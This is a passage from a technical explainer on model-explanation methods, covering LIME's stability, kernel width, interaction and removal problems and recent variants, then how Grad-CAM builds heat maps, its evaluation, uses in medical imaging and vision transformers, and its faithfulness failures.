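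Some LIME explanations are stable without any repair. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on a newsgroup post about cryptography, and it selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. They also trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS risk scores and used LIME to explain its predictions for two people, 50 times each. The same five features, including race and age, appeared consistently for both.

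The only way to know whether a particular explanation is stable is to repeat it. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose two measures of stability in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*. The first is the share of listed features that two runs have in common, averaged over every pair of runs. If three runs return "age, income, debt", "age, income, job" and "age, income, debt", the pairs share two, three and two of their three features, so the index is 78%. The second measure checks whether each feature's coefficient is statistically the same from run to run. A user needs both because a feature could appear in every list with widely varying coefficients.

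There is no useful theoretical figure for how many copies are enough. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients of image LIME come close to their final values once the number of copies passes a bound that grows with *d*⁷ × e^(4/width²), where *d* is the number of superpixels. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is e^64, or about 6 × 10^27. For 60 superpixels, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the full bound exceeds 10^49 copies. But 60 superpixels have only 2^60 possible masks, or about 10^18, and running each one once would give the final values exactly.

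The bound is so loose because, at several steps, the proof replaces the weight of every copy with the lowest possible weight, which belongs to an image with all its superpixels replaced. At the default width this weight is e^−8, about 0.0003, and the bound divides by its eighth power. A typical copy has half its superpixels replaced and a weight of about 0.5, whose eighth power is 0.004. When Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit, with only 1,000 copies per run, the coefficients were close to the predicted values. The corresponding bound for text is even looser, with a factor of e^(10/width²).

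### Kernel width

Using more copies makes the coefficients more precise for a given neighbourhood, but the neighbourhood itself may be a poor choice. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one text against the kernel width. It was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which includes the default of 0.25. The word therefore appears to count against the prediction at one width and for it at another, and few readers ever see this setting.

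The sign can change because a word's effect depends on the rest of the text, as with "good" in "not good film", and the width determines which versions of the text count most. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, show the same problem with a single numeric input, using a curve that falls near the point of interest and rises further along. A straight line fitted to a narrow stretch slopes downwards, but a wider stretch includes some of the rise. They judged the default width too large for this curve, and even 0.5 seemed too large. A width of about 0.25 looked reasonable at the point they examined, but it might not suit another point on the same curve.

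Zhang and colleagues tested how the neighbourhood affects LIME's explanations, using artificial data for which they knew the features that determined each label. Three of the eight features divided the data into six regions, and within each region three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In three of the regions, LIME mostly listed the features that divided the data rather than the three that determined the label there. For one of these points, they then sampled the copies ten times closer to it, and LIME recovered the three local features. The earlier list was not simply wrong, because the dividing features do affect the output when copies fall in other regions.

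When the data has many columns, LIME's random copies can all lie at roughly the same distance from the original, so the kernel gives them roughly the same weight. Visani and colleagues trained a model on credit data with 100 variables, and LIME gave almost all of the variables small coefficients of similar size. They conclude that users have to reduce the number of variables before training the model, which is of little help to someone who has to explain an existing model.

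OptiLIME, a variant from the same research group, tries many widths and picks a compromise between fit and stability. For the curve in *Green LIME*, it chose a width of 0.296. However, the search requires running LIME repeatedly, and Zhou and colleagues point out that it does not improve stability at any given width. The chosen width also depends on how much the user values stability relative to fit, so OptiLIME does not provide the principled choice that Mardaoui and Garreau found missing. Users can at least run LIME at several widths and disregard any coefficient whose sign changes.

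### Parts that matter only together

A linear surrogate adds up separate contributions, so it represents a model poorly when the model needs several parts of the input at once. The error can be large. For Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, LIME gives each of *p* superpixels a coefficient of about 1/2^(*p*−1), which halves with each added superpixel.

The detector returns 1 only if all *p* superpixels stay. Each stays with probability one half, so all *p* stay with probability 1/2^*p*, which is also the detector's average output. If one of them is certain to stay, only the other *p* − 1 are left to chance, and the average rises to 1/2^(*p*−1). The difference between the two averages is 1/2^*p*, and doubling it, as the large-width formula requires, gives 1/2^(*p*−1). The rest of this table follows from the same averages:

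| Superpixels needed | Coefficient of each | Surrogate's output for the original image | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The detector outputs 1 for the original image in every row. With five superpixels, the surrogate returns only 0.19, and a reader who sees five coefficients of 0.06 could conclude that nothing in the picture matters much. The ranking is still correct, because all the other superpixels get zero.

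With ten superpixels, sampling noise can also spoil the ranking. A random copy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping all ten, so in about 38% of runs with 1,000 copies, the detector returns 0 for every randomly altered copy. The only nonzero score then comes from the unaltered original, which contains every superpixel and so can't show which ones matter. More copies would restore the ranking but leave the coefficients at 0.002. Correcting their size requires a surrogate with terms for interactions between superpixels.

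### What removal does to the input

LIME fits its coefficients to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, with about half the superpixels painted over or half the words deleted. These copies are often unlike any input the model receives in use, so its outputs on them may have little to do with its behaviour on real inputs.

Even for a simple text model, deleting words can distort LIME's coefficients. Many text classifiers represent a document by TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. The classifier then rescales the values so that their squares add up to one, so deleting one word raises the values of all the others. Mardaoui and Garreau studied a model that multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They found that if no single word dominates the text, each coefficient is about 1.36 times the word's contribution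 to the original text's score. They derived this figure for a very large width, but it also matched LIME's results on a text of 29 distinct words at the default settings. The factor is the same for every word, so the ranking is unaffected, but reading a coefficient as the word's actual contribution overestimates it by about a third.

With images, removal can have too little effect. By default, LIME replaces a superpixel with its average colour, which leaves a uniform patch such as the white square unchanged. The same problem can occur when the patch isn't uniform. Suppose the detector requires every pixel of a shape to be brighter than 0.5, and the shape lies inside a superpixel with brightness values between 0.6 and 0.9. The average is also above 0.5, so the detector returns 1 for every copy and the superpixel gets a coefficient of zero, even though painting it black would have changed the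 detector's output.

With a fixed replacement colour, LIME also cannot measure the effect of a superpixel that is already that colour. Garreau and Mardaoui applied LIME, with black as the replacement, to a linear model whose weights were highest in the lower right corner of the image. The superpixel in that corner was already black, so it got a coefficient of zero, although painting it white would have raised the output considerably. Running LIME with two or three replacement colours takes little effort and can reveal both problems.

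Some variants of LIME try to produce more realistic copies of tabular data. CALIME respects causal relationships between columns, but Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *ABLE* that it has to infer them from a reference dataset, which may not be available. DLIME uses real training examples near the input instead of artificial copies. This removes the randomness, but Visani and colleagues warn that the surrogate may fit badly where training examples are scarce.

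The artificial copies also let a model's maker manipulate LIME's explanations. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a biased classifier can be built to look harmless when LIME is used to explain it.

### What the parts cannot express

LIME can only give credit to the parts it switches on and off, so it can't explain the "retro" label of the sepia photograph. If LIME replaces each superpixel with its average colour, every copy is still sepia, so the output should barely change and all the coefficients should be close to zero. If LIME replaces superpixels with grey, the output may fall as more of the picture turns grey, but then every superpixel gets some of the credit. LIME would still highlight the five with the largest coefficients, and a viewer would look for something special about those patches.

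In text, LIME can't show that a missing word mattered, because, as Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the altered copies contain only words from the original. If a model marks a review as negative because the review lacks the word "recommend", none of the copies will test the effect of adding it, and LIME will attribute the prediction to the words that are present.

LIME has a similar problem with time when it explains the sepsis network. It treats a patient's temperature at each hour as a separate feature, so it can show that the latest readings mattered but not that the temperature was rising. Zhou and colleagues describe applying methods like LIME to such data as an open problem. More samples or a different kernel width won't help in any of these cases. The user has to suspect beforehand what matters and define parts to match, such as "the colour tone of the whole picture" or "the trend over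 six hours".

### Checking the local fit

Users can check an explanation with the weighted R² that the LIME software returns:

R² = 1 − Σ π (*f* − *g*)² / Σ π (*f* − *f̄*)²

The sums run over the altered copies. For each copy, π is the weight, *f* is the model's output and *g* is the surrogate's output. *f̄* is the weighted average of the model's outputs. An R² of 0 means the surrogate does no better than always returning that average. A low R² means the coefficients leave out much of the model's behaviour. For the detector that needs five superpixels, R² would be only about 0.16, even though LIME would pick out the right five given enough copies.

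A high R² is less informative than a low one. If the model is linear in the pixels, LIME's surrogate fits it perfectly, so R² is 1 whatever the replacement colour. Two colours can still yield different explanations, and one of them may give zero weight to a patch on which the model relies heavily. R² compares the surrogate with the model only on the copies LIME drew. It doesn't measure whether those copies were realistic, or whether LIME ever made the important change to the original image.

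The model's outputs for the copies may also be too similar. Khadka and colleagues illustrate this with an input far from the decision boundary, the line where the model switches from one label to another. The model and the surrogate both give the same label to every point near the input, but the surrogate's boundary runs in quite a different direction from the model's. The surrogate's coefficients would therefore mislead someone who wants to know what would change the label.

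R² is also slightly too high, because LIME calculates it on the same copies it used to fit the surrogate. With 1,000 equally weighted copies and 100 superpixels, even outputs unrelated to the superpixels would give an R² of about 0.10. Calculating R² on a fresh set of copies is a fairer test, but it requires more model runs. Researchers also use different versions of R². *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) counts all copies equally, so its values are not comparable with those from the LIME software.

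### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Recent variants are mostly designed to improve the fit, either by choosing better copies or by replacing the linear surrogate. HF-LIME, from *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), does both. It draws copies directly from a ball around the input, whereas LIME samples widely and then gives distant copies a low weight. Its surrogate is piecewise linear, so the slope for a feature can change. For example, a term for age might be zero up to 50 and rise steadily after that, which a single coefficient can't represent. The surrogate can also include terms for interactions between features.

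Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five tabular datasets, with three types of model and six kernel widths. They measured how far the surrogate's probability typically was from the model's on 50,000 new points around each input. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier variant that uses the same ball sampling with a linear surrogate, reduced the error by 47%, so most of the gain came from the sampling. The comparison favours both variants because the test points came from the same kind of ball as their training points.

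HF-LIME's error can still be large. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, HF-LIME reduced the error at LIME's default width from 0.985 to 0.287, so its estimates were still off by about 29 percentage points. LEMON did better, with an error of 0.228. The choice of width also matters as much as before. For one model of the wine data, HF-LIME's error was 0.003 at a width of 0.1 and 0.245 at the default. The ball sampling picks directions at random, so it can still produce combinations of values that never occur in real data.

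Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree as the surrogate. They train an ordinary decision tree on the altered copies, then convert it into a small neural network with gradual splits and adjust it to match the model more closely. They report that it consistently fits better than traditional surrogates on several tabular datasets. Their method takes more computation, and a reader may have to follow a path through a tree to understand its explanation.

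Stadler and colleagues' method, Green LIME, keeps the linear surrogate but calculates where to place the copies so that they provide the most information about the coefficients. For a model with one feature, the copies form two clusters, one on either side of the input. They compared Green LIME with ordinary LIME at 11 points on their curve, with 100 runs at each point and only ten copies per run, and Green LIME's average error was lower at almost every point. Using fewer copies could help when a model takes a lot of compute to run. But they assume that the kernel width is already right, and they set it with OptiLIME's method, which requires many runs of LIME. They also tested Green LIME with only one feature.

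ABLE, a method by Khadka and colleagues, takes points near the input and changes each one just enough to flip the model's label, then changes the flipped point just enough to restore the label. The two new points lie close together on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and ABLE fits its linear surrogate to many such pairs. Khadka and colleagues tested it on six tabular datasets with three types of neural network. ABLE had the best fit in 16 of the 18 combinations and the best stability in 12. They tried four versions of ABLE on each combination, which may have given it more chances to come first. ABLE's coefficients are also narrower in scope than LIME's, since they describe what would flip the label rather than what raises or lowers the probability around the input.

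All four tests used tabular data, and Shrestha and colleagues leave images to future work. Better sampling and more flexible surrogates don't change which parts of the input LIME can switch on and off, so its explanation of a photograph still depends on the superpixels and the replacement colour.

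## How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) uses the numbers inside an image network as it processes the original picture, whereas LIME uses a model's outputs on many altered copies of the input. Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM), an earlier method from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015).

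### Class activation mapping

CAM needs a network that ends in global average pooling. After the last convolutional layer, such a network reduces each feature map to a single number, the average of its cells. Each class score is a weighted sum of these averages:

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c × (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

Here A^k_ij is the value of feature map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, Z is the number of cells in a map, and w_k^c is the weight that connects map *k* to class *c*. The order of the additions makes no difference to the score. Adding over the feature maps first gives one value for each position:

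M_c(*i*, *j*) = Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij

This grid is the class activation map. The average of its cells is the class score, so the map divides the score exactly among the positions. CAM then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. In one picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the rounded upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

Many networks don't end this way. VGG-16, a 16-layer network that both groups of researchers used, passes its feature maps through several fully connected layers, so no single weight connects a feature map to a class. To use CAM, Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers, add a new convolutional layer and a pooling step, and retrain the network on 1.3 million images. The share of images that VGG misclassified rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional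 layers reduced it to 44.9%. CAM's other drawback is that its map explains the rebuilt network, which is of limited use to someone who wants to understand the original.

### From a class score to a heat map

Grad-CAM works on the original network because it calculates a weight for each feature map from gradients. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a class and run the network forward once. Keep the class score and the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
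2. Work backwards from the score to find its gradient at every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over all positions in a feature map, which gives the map a single weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Set negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and display it as colours.

Steps 2 and 3 correspond to the first formula below, and steps 4 and 5 to the second:

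α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

The score of class *c* is y^c, the weight of feature map *k* is α_k^c, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use the score before softmax, so other classes' scores do not affect the map. The user can choose any class, including one the network ranked low.

Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because earlier layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and the fully connected layers no longer keep track of position. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps for "tiger cat" located the animal less well the earlier the layer was. However, the last convolutional layer gives a coarse map. In VGG-16 it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-by-224 image.

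Steps 3 and 4 combine each feature map, which shows where a pattern occurs, with a weight that estimates how much the pattern counts towards the class. Using one weight per map assumes that a pattern counts equally wherever it appears. This assumption holds exactly for a network that ends in global average pooling. With fully connected layers, the gradients can differ between positions, and averaging them can produce a misleading map.

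Step 5 removes regions that count against the class, which often belong to other objects. To test this step, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error rate was 59.65% with the step and 74.98% without it. Replacing each gradient with its absolute value lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, but they kept the signs because the maps looked worse without them. They note that most ImageNet pictures contain objects of only one class, so the test can't show whether a map separates one class from another.

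Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, while LIME by default runs the model 1,000 times for an image. But Grad-CAM users need access to the network's internal values, which a company that offers its model only as an online service may not provide.

### A worked example

Suppose a small network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, one that responds to pointed ears and one that responds to floppy ears. The network averages each map (global average pooling) and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the two averages. For "cat", the pointed-ear average has a weight of 2 and the floppy-ear average has a weight of −1. For "dog", these weights are swapped.

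| Position | Pointed ears | Floppy ears | CAM, "cat" | Grad-CAM, "cat", before step 5 | Grad-CAM, "cat" | Grad-CAM, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The pointed-ear map averages 1.5 and the floppy-ear map averages 1, so the score for "cat" is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. The four CAM values for "cat" also average 2.

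For Grad-CAM, raising any cell of the pointed-ear map by 1 raises that map's average by 0.25 and the cat score by 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5 at all four positions. The map's weight is the average of these gradients, which is also 0.5. The same calculation gives a weight of −0.25 for the floppy-ear map. Both weights are a quarter of CAM's because Z is 4, so before step 5 every Grad-CAM value is a quarter of the corresponding CAM value. This factor disappears when the software rescales the map for display. The only remaining difference is that Grad-CAM drops the negative value at the bottom right.

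In this network, each value before step 5 is exactly how much the cat score would fall if both feature maps were zero at that position. At the top left, the value is 2, and the score would fall from 2 to 0. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same result here as occluding the cells of the feature maps. In a network with fully connected layers, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so the values are estimates and can be far off.

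### Fine detail, counter-evidence and other outputs

A 14-by-14 map can show that the cat mattered, but not which of its details did. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combine Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back to individual pixels and lets only positive gradients through active units. Multiplying the two maps pixel by pixel gives Guided Grad-CAM. For "tiger cat", it shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes but not the dog beside it.

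Selvaraju and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation maps, which supply the fine detail in the combined picture, were indistinguishable for "tiger cat" and "boxer". The information about the class comes only from the coarse map, which selects the area where the fine detail remains visible. The stripes in the combined picture therefore don't prove that stripes were the reason for "tiger cat" rather than some other label.

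A second variant reverses the sign of every gradient before averaging, so the final map keeps the regions that lower the score. In the worked example, the reversed weights for "cat" are −0.5 and 0.25, and the map's only positive value is 0.5, at the bottom right. Setting the feature maps to zero there would raise the cat score from 2 to 2.5. Selvaraju and colleagues call these maps counterfactual explanations, although the method never runs the network on a changed picture.

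Grad-CAM can start from any output that the network computes from the feature maps using differentiable operations, not just a class score. For a captioning system built on VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues started from the log-probability of the whole caption. One caption mentioned a man and a pizza, and the map covered both but not a nearby woman, whom the caption did not mention.

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to visual question answering, in which a system answers a written question about a picture. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the red lower part and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap. When asked "What is the person hitting?", a system built on AlexNet answered "Tennis ball", but the map did not cover the ball. They concluded that the system had guessed from context and could be risky to rely on.

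### Tests of location and faithfulness

The main test used the ImageNet localisation challenge, in which a method must name the object and draw a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells whose values were at least 15% of the map's highest value and drew the box around the largest connected patch. The table also includes c-MWP, which traces the evidence for a class down through the network as probabilities, and a method based on pixel gradients.

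| Method | Localisation error, top class | Localisation error, top five classes | Classification error, top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM on the rebuilt VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Pixel gradients on VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP on VGG-16 | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM has a small lead over CAM for the top class because CAM's rebuilt network classified fewer images correctly. An answer counts only if both the class and the box are right. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM got both right for 43.49% of the images. The network classified 69.62% of the images correctly, so Grad-CAM's boxes were right for 62% of those. The same calculation gives 64% for CAM, so its boxes were slightly better. CAM also had the lower overall error with five guesses, where the networks' accuracy differs less. Grad-CAM still has a practical advantage,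 since it performed about as well without any retraining.

In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the hottest point of its map falls on an object of the named class. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network's five most probable classes, some of which were not in the picture. For an absent class, the method scored a hit if the map's highest value was below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. The score combines finding objects with recognising that they are absent, so it doesn't show how much of Grad-CAM's lead came from better maps.

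Neither test measures faithfulness, because both compare the map with the object's position rather than with what the network used. If a network recognises cars by a white square in the corner, as Birchfield's did, a faithful map would highlight the square and fail both tests. To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion: they covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how the score changed and calculated the rank correlation between those changes and the heat map. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.261, compared with 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

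A rank correlation of 1 means that two maps put the patches in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. At 0.254, the maps would agree about six times in ten on which of two randomly chosen patches matters more, compared with five in ten by chance. Grad-CAM's maps were closer to the occlusion maps than those of earlier methods, but still far from them, even though the two looked very similar for the photograph of the cat and the dog. Some of the gap may come from the test itself. Grad-CAM gives every patch that counts against the class a value of zero, so it can't rank those patches, and an occlusion map changes with the size of the covering patch.

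Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to less than one in a quadrillion, yet the map for "tiger cat" still covered the cat. They present this as robustness, but a map that stays the same can't explain why the network's answer changed. A displayed map is scaled to its own highest value, so it shows where the support for a class lies, not how strong it is.

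### The doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues intended Grad-CAM partly for finding faults in a model, and their main example is a network that distinguishes doctors from nurses. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on the top 250 pictures for each job from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images.

The heat maps showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles to tell doctors from nurses. It had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. Selvaraju and colleagues found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%. In the example maps, the retrained network relied on a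 white coat and stethoscope for a doctor and on short sleeves for a nurse.

Grad-CAM is best suited to this use. The developers saw a possible fault in the map, then confirmed it by counting the training pictures and changing them. The map alone could not have shown that the network used gender, because the face could also be highlighted if the network used age, glasses or a surgical mask. A table of errors by gender might have revealed the problem too, but only if someone had already thought to check gender. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Selvaraju and colleagues report the 90% on "a more balanced test set". If this differs from the first test set, part of the rise may come from the change of test pictures.

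### Where researchers use it in 2026

Grad-CAM is especially common in medical imaging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of explanations for three-dimensional scans and found that Grad-CAM and its variants were the most common family of methods. For these scans, the only change to the formula is to average the gradients over depth as well as height and width. However, the coarse map can hide a small lesion, and most of the studies displayed the result as flat slices.

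Grad-CAM also accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of explanation methods counted in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a 2026 review. Another 2026 review, *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, covers 127 studies based on photographs. Of these, 31 used Grad-CAM, one used LIME, and 80 reported no explanation method. Explanations are even rarer in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, where only 40 of 213 studies used any.

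*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) recommends Grad-CAM for a quick check that a model reading microscope slides responds to tissue rather than pen marks or folds. The review advises researchers to cover or blur the highlighted region and run the model again before claiming that the region caused the prediction. It also notes that regulators in the United States and Europe have not specified what evidence an explanation must provide.

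### Adapting it to vision transformers

Many image models are now vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token with information from the others. The standard design adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, and computes the class scores from this token alone.

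*Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) gives a typical adaptation. It leaves out the class token and treats each position in the remaining token vectors as a feature map with one value per patch. It then applies the two Grad-CAM formulas unchanged and puts the patches back in their original positions. In an example from the guide *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a model has 145 tokens, so dropping the class token leaves 144, which form a 12 by 12 grid.

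Choosing a layer is harder in a transformer than in a convolutional network. The pneumonia paper takes its values from the end of the last layer. In the standard design, the patch tokens at that point no longer affect the class scores, so their gradients are zero, the map is blank, and users have to choose an earlier point in the network. This problem doesn't arise in transformers that average their patch tokens to compute the scores. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that even the original CAM formula works for these.

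Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how much such choices matter in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*. A user has to choose a layer, one of several sets of values within it, and whether to take the weights from the gradients of the patch tokens or of the class token. For one standard transformer, these options give well over 100 maps of the same picture. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer.

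Few papers report these choices. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a similar method to transformers, and 101 of them cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work that did. Without these details, readers can't reproduce the map or tell whether the researchers picked the most convincing of many maps.

Even when a transformer's heat map is fully specified, a highlighted patch may not be where the evidence was, because after several layers of attention a token may contain information from distant parts of the picture. Convolutional networks have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) mentions this mixing as one reason why activity inside CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, does not correspond neatly to the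 objects in a picture.

They started Grad-CAM from the match score. For the text "a green square" and a picture with a red square and a green circle, the map highlighted both shapes. They concluded that CLIP detects colour and shape separately and fails to connect them. The map fits this conclusion but comes from a single picture. They then looked for more evidence in individual units of the network.

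Some gradient methods are designed specifically for transformers. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2025) computes gradients for the attention values, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. It combines the results from all layers, so the user does not have to pick one.

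## Where Grad-CAM goes wrong

Grad-CAM can mislead even on convolutional networks, for which Selvaraju and colleagues designed it. Its heat map may highlight a region that the network did not use and omit one that it did. One cause is that Grad-CAM averages all the gradients of a feature map into a single weight.

### What the averaging loses

Suppose the last convolutional layer of a small network produces two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. A fully connected layer multiplies each of the eight values by its own weight and adds the results to get the class score, with no added constant (bias). The gradient of the score at each cell is that cell's weight. This network can treat the same pattern differently in different places, unlike the one that told cats from dogs by their ears.

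| Position | Map 1 | Gradient, map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient, map 2 | True contribution | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

A position's true contribution is its value times its gradient, summed over both maps. The four contributions add up to 4, the class score.

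Grad-CAM first averages the gradients for each map. In map 1, the 1 and the −1 cancel, so the map gets a weight of 0 and doesn't affect the heat map. Map 2 gets a weight of 0.5, so the heat map is half of map 2. It marks the top right and the bottom left equally, although the bottom left contributes nothing, and it leaves out the top left, which contributes as much as the top right. The variant that reverses the gradients to find counter-evidence also fails. Its weights are 0 and −0.5, so its heat map has no positive values and is blank, even though the bottom right lowers the score by 4.

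Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced such errors to the averaging, since a single weight per feature map treats every position alike. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding over the maps:

H^c(*i*, *j*) = Σ_k (∂y^c/∂A^k_ij) × A^k_ij

In the example, this gives the true contributions exactly. After the usual step of setting negative values to zero, the heat map marks the two top cells equally.

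Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM, applied to the last convolutional layer, highlights only positions that raise the class score if just one fully connected layer follows. The score is then a sum of values times weights, plus any bias, and HiResCAM displays the terms of that sum. If several fully connected layers follow, as in VGG-16, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee. If the network ends in global average pooling, as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets do, averaging the gradients loses no information, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same map. The error in the example therefore can't occur at the last convolutional layer of these networks.

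To compare the methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin therefore had to build versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling. They showed 42 crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without saying which method had produced which map. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object, which made its maps more plausible than HiResCAM's even though they were less faithful to the model. For sofas, 80% of the answers called Grad-CAM's map more focused on the sofa and 13% chose HiResCAM's.

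The error can also make a sound network look faulty. Draelos and Carin give examples from a network that reads chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) used a deletion test to measure how much Grad-CAM's gradient averaging matters in an ordinary network. The test deletes pixels, hottest first, and averages the class probability over the whole process. A lower score is better, because deleting pixels that matter should make the probability fall quickly. On 180 brain scans, Grad-CAM scored 0.465 and HiResCAM 0.442. On 180 everyday photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.361 and HiResCAM 0.341. By this measure, HiResCAM is slightly more faithful.

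### Regions the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that cannot use the bottom of the picture. They started from a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows, and throughout training they held at zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. The other five rows still carry some information from lower in the picture, because the filters of successive layers overlap, but the bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, cannot affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation pictures correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without this restriction.

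They then made two sets of 100 test pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one in the upper part and one mainly in the strip. They made the first set by joining parts of two photographs, and the second by prompting an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another. A faithful heat map would leave the strip dark.

The score for heat in the strip is the square root of the sum of the strip's squared values, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score 49%. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated pictures. Because of the square root, a score of 22.7% means that the strip's squared values make up only about 5% of the map's total. Most of the heat was therefore in the part the network could use, but some of it fell on an animal that had no influence on the answer.

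This happens because the convolutional layers process the whole picture before the block takes effect, so a feature map that responds to fur responds to both animals. Its weight depends only on how the network uses fur in the upper part, but Grad-CAM applies that weight to the entire map.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for a simpler, untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the picture. If the weights are random, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least

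((V − 20) / √V) × √(h′w′ / 16π) × (τ² / hw) × ‖m‖

V is the number of filters, and *h* × *w* and *h*′ × *w*′ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling. τ² is the variance of the random weights, and ‖m‖ measures the brightness of the image patch at that position. With more than 20 filters, the bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that the network ignores.

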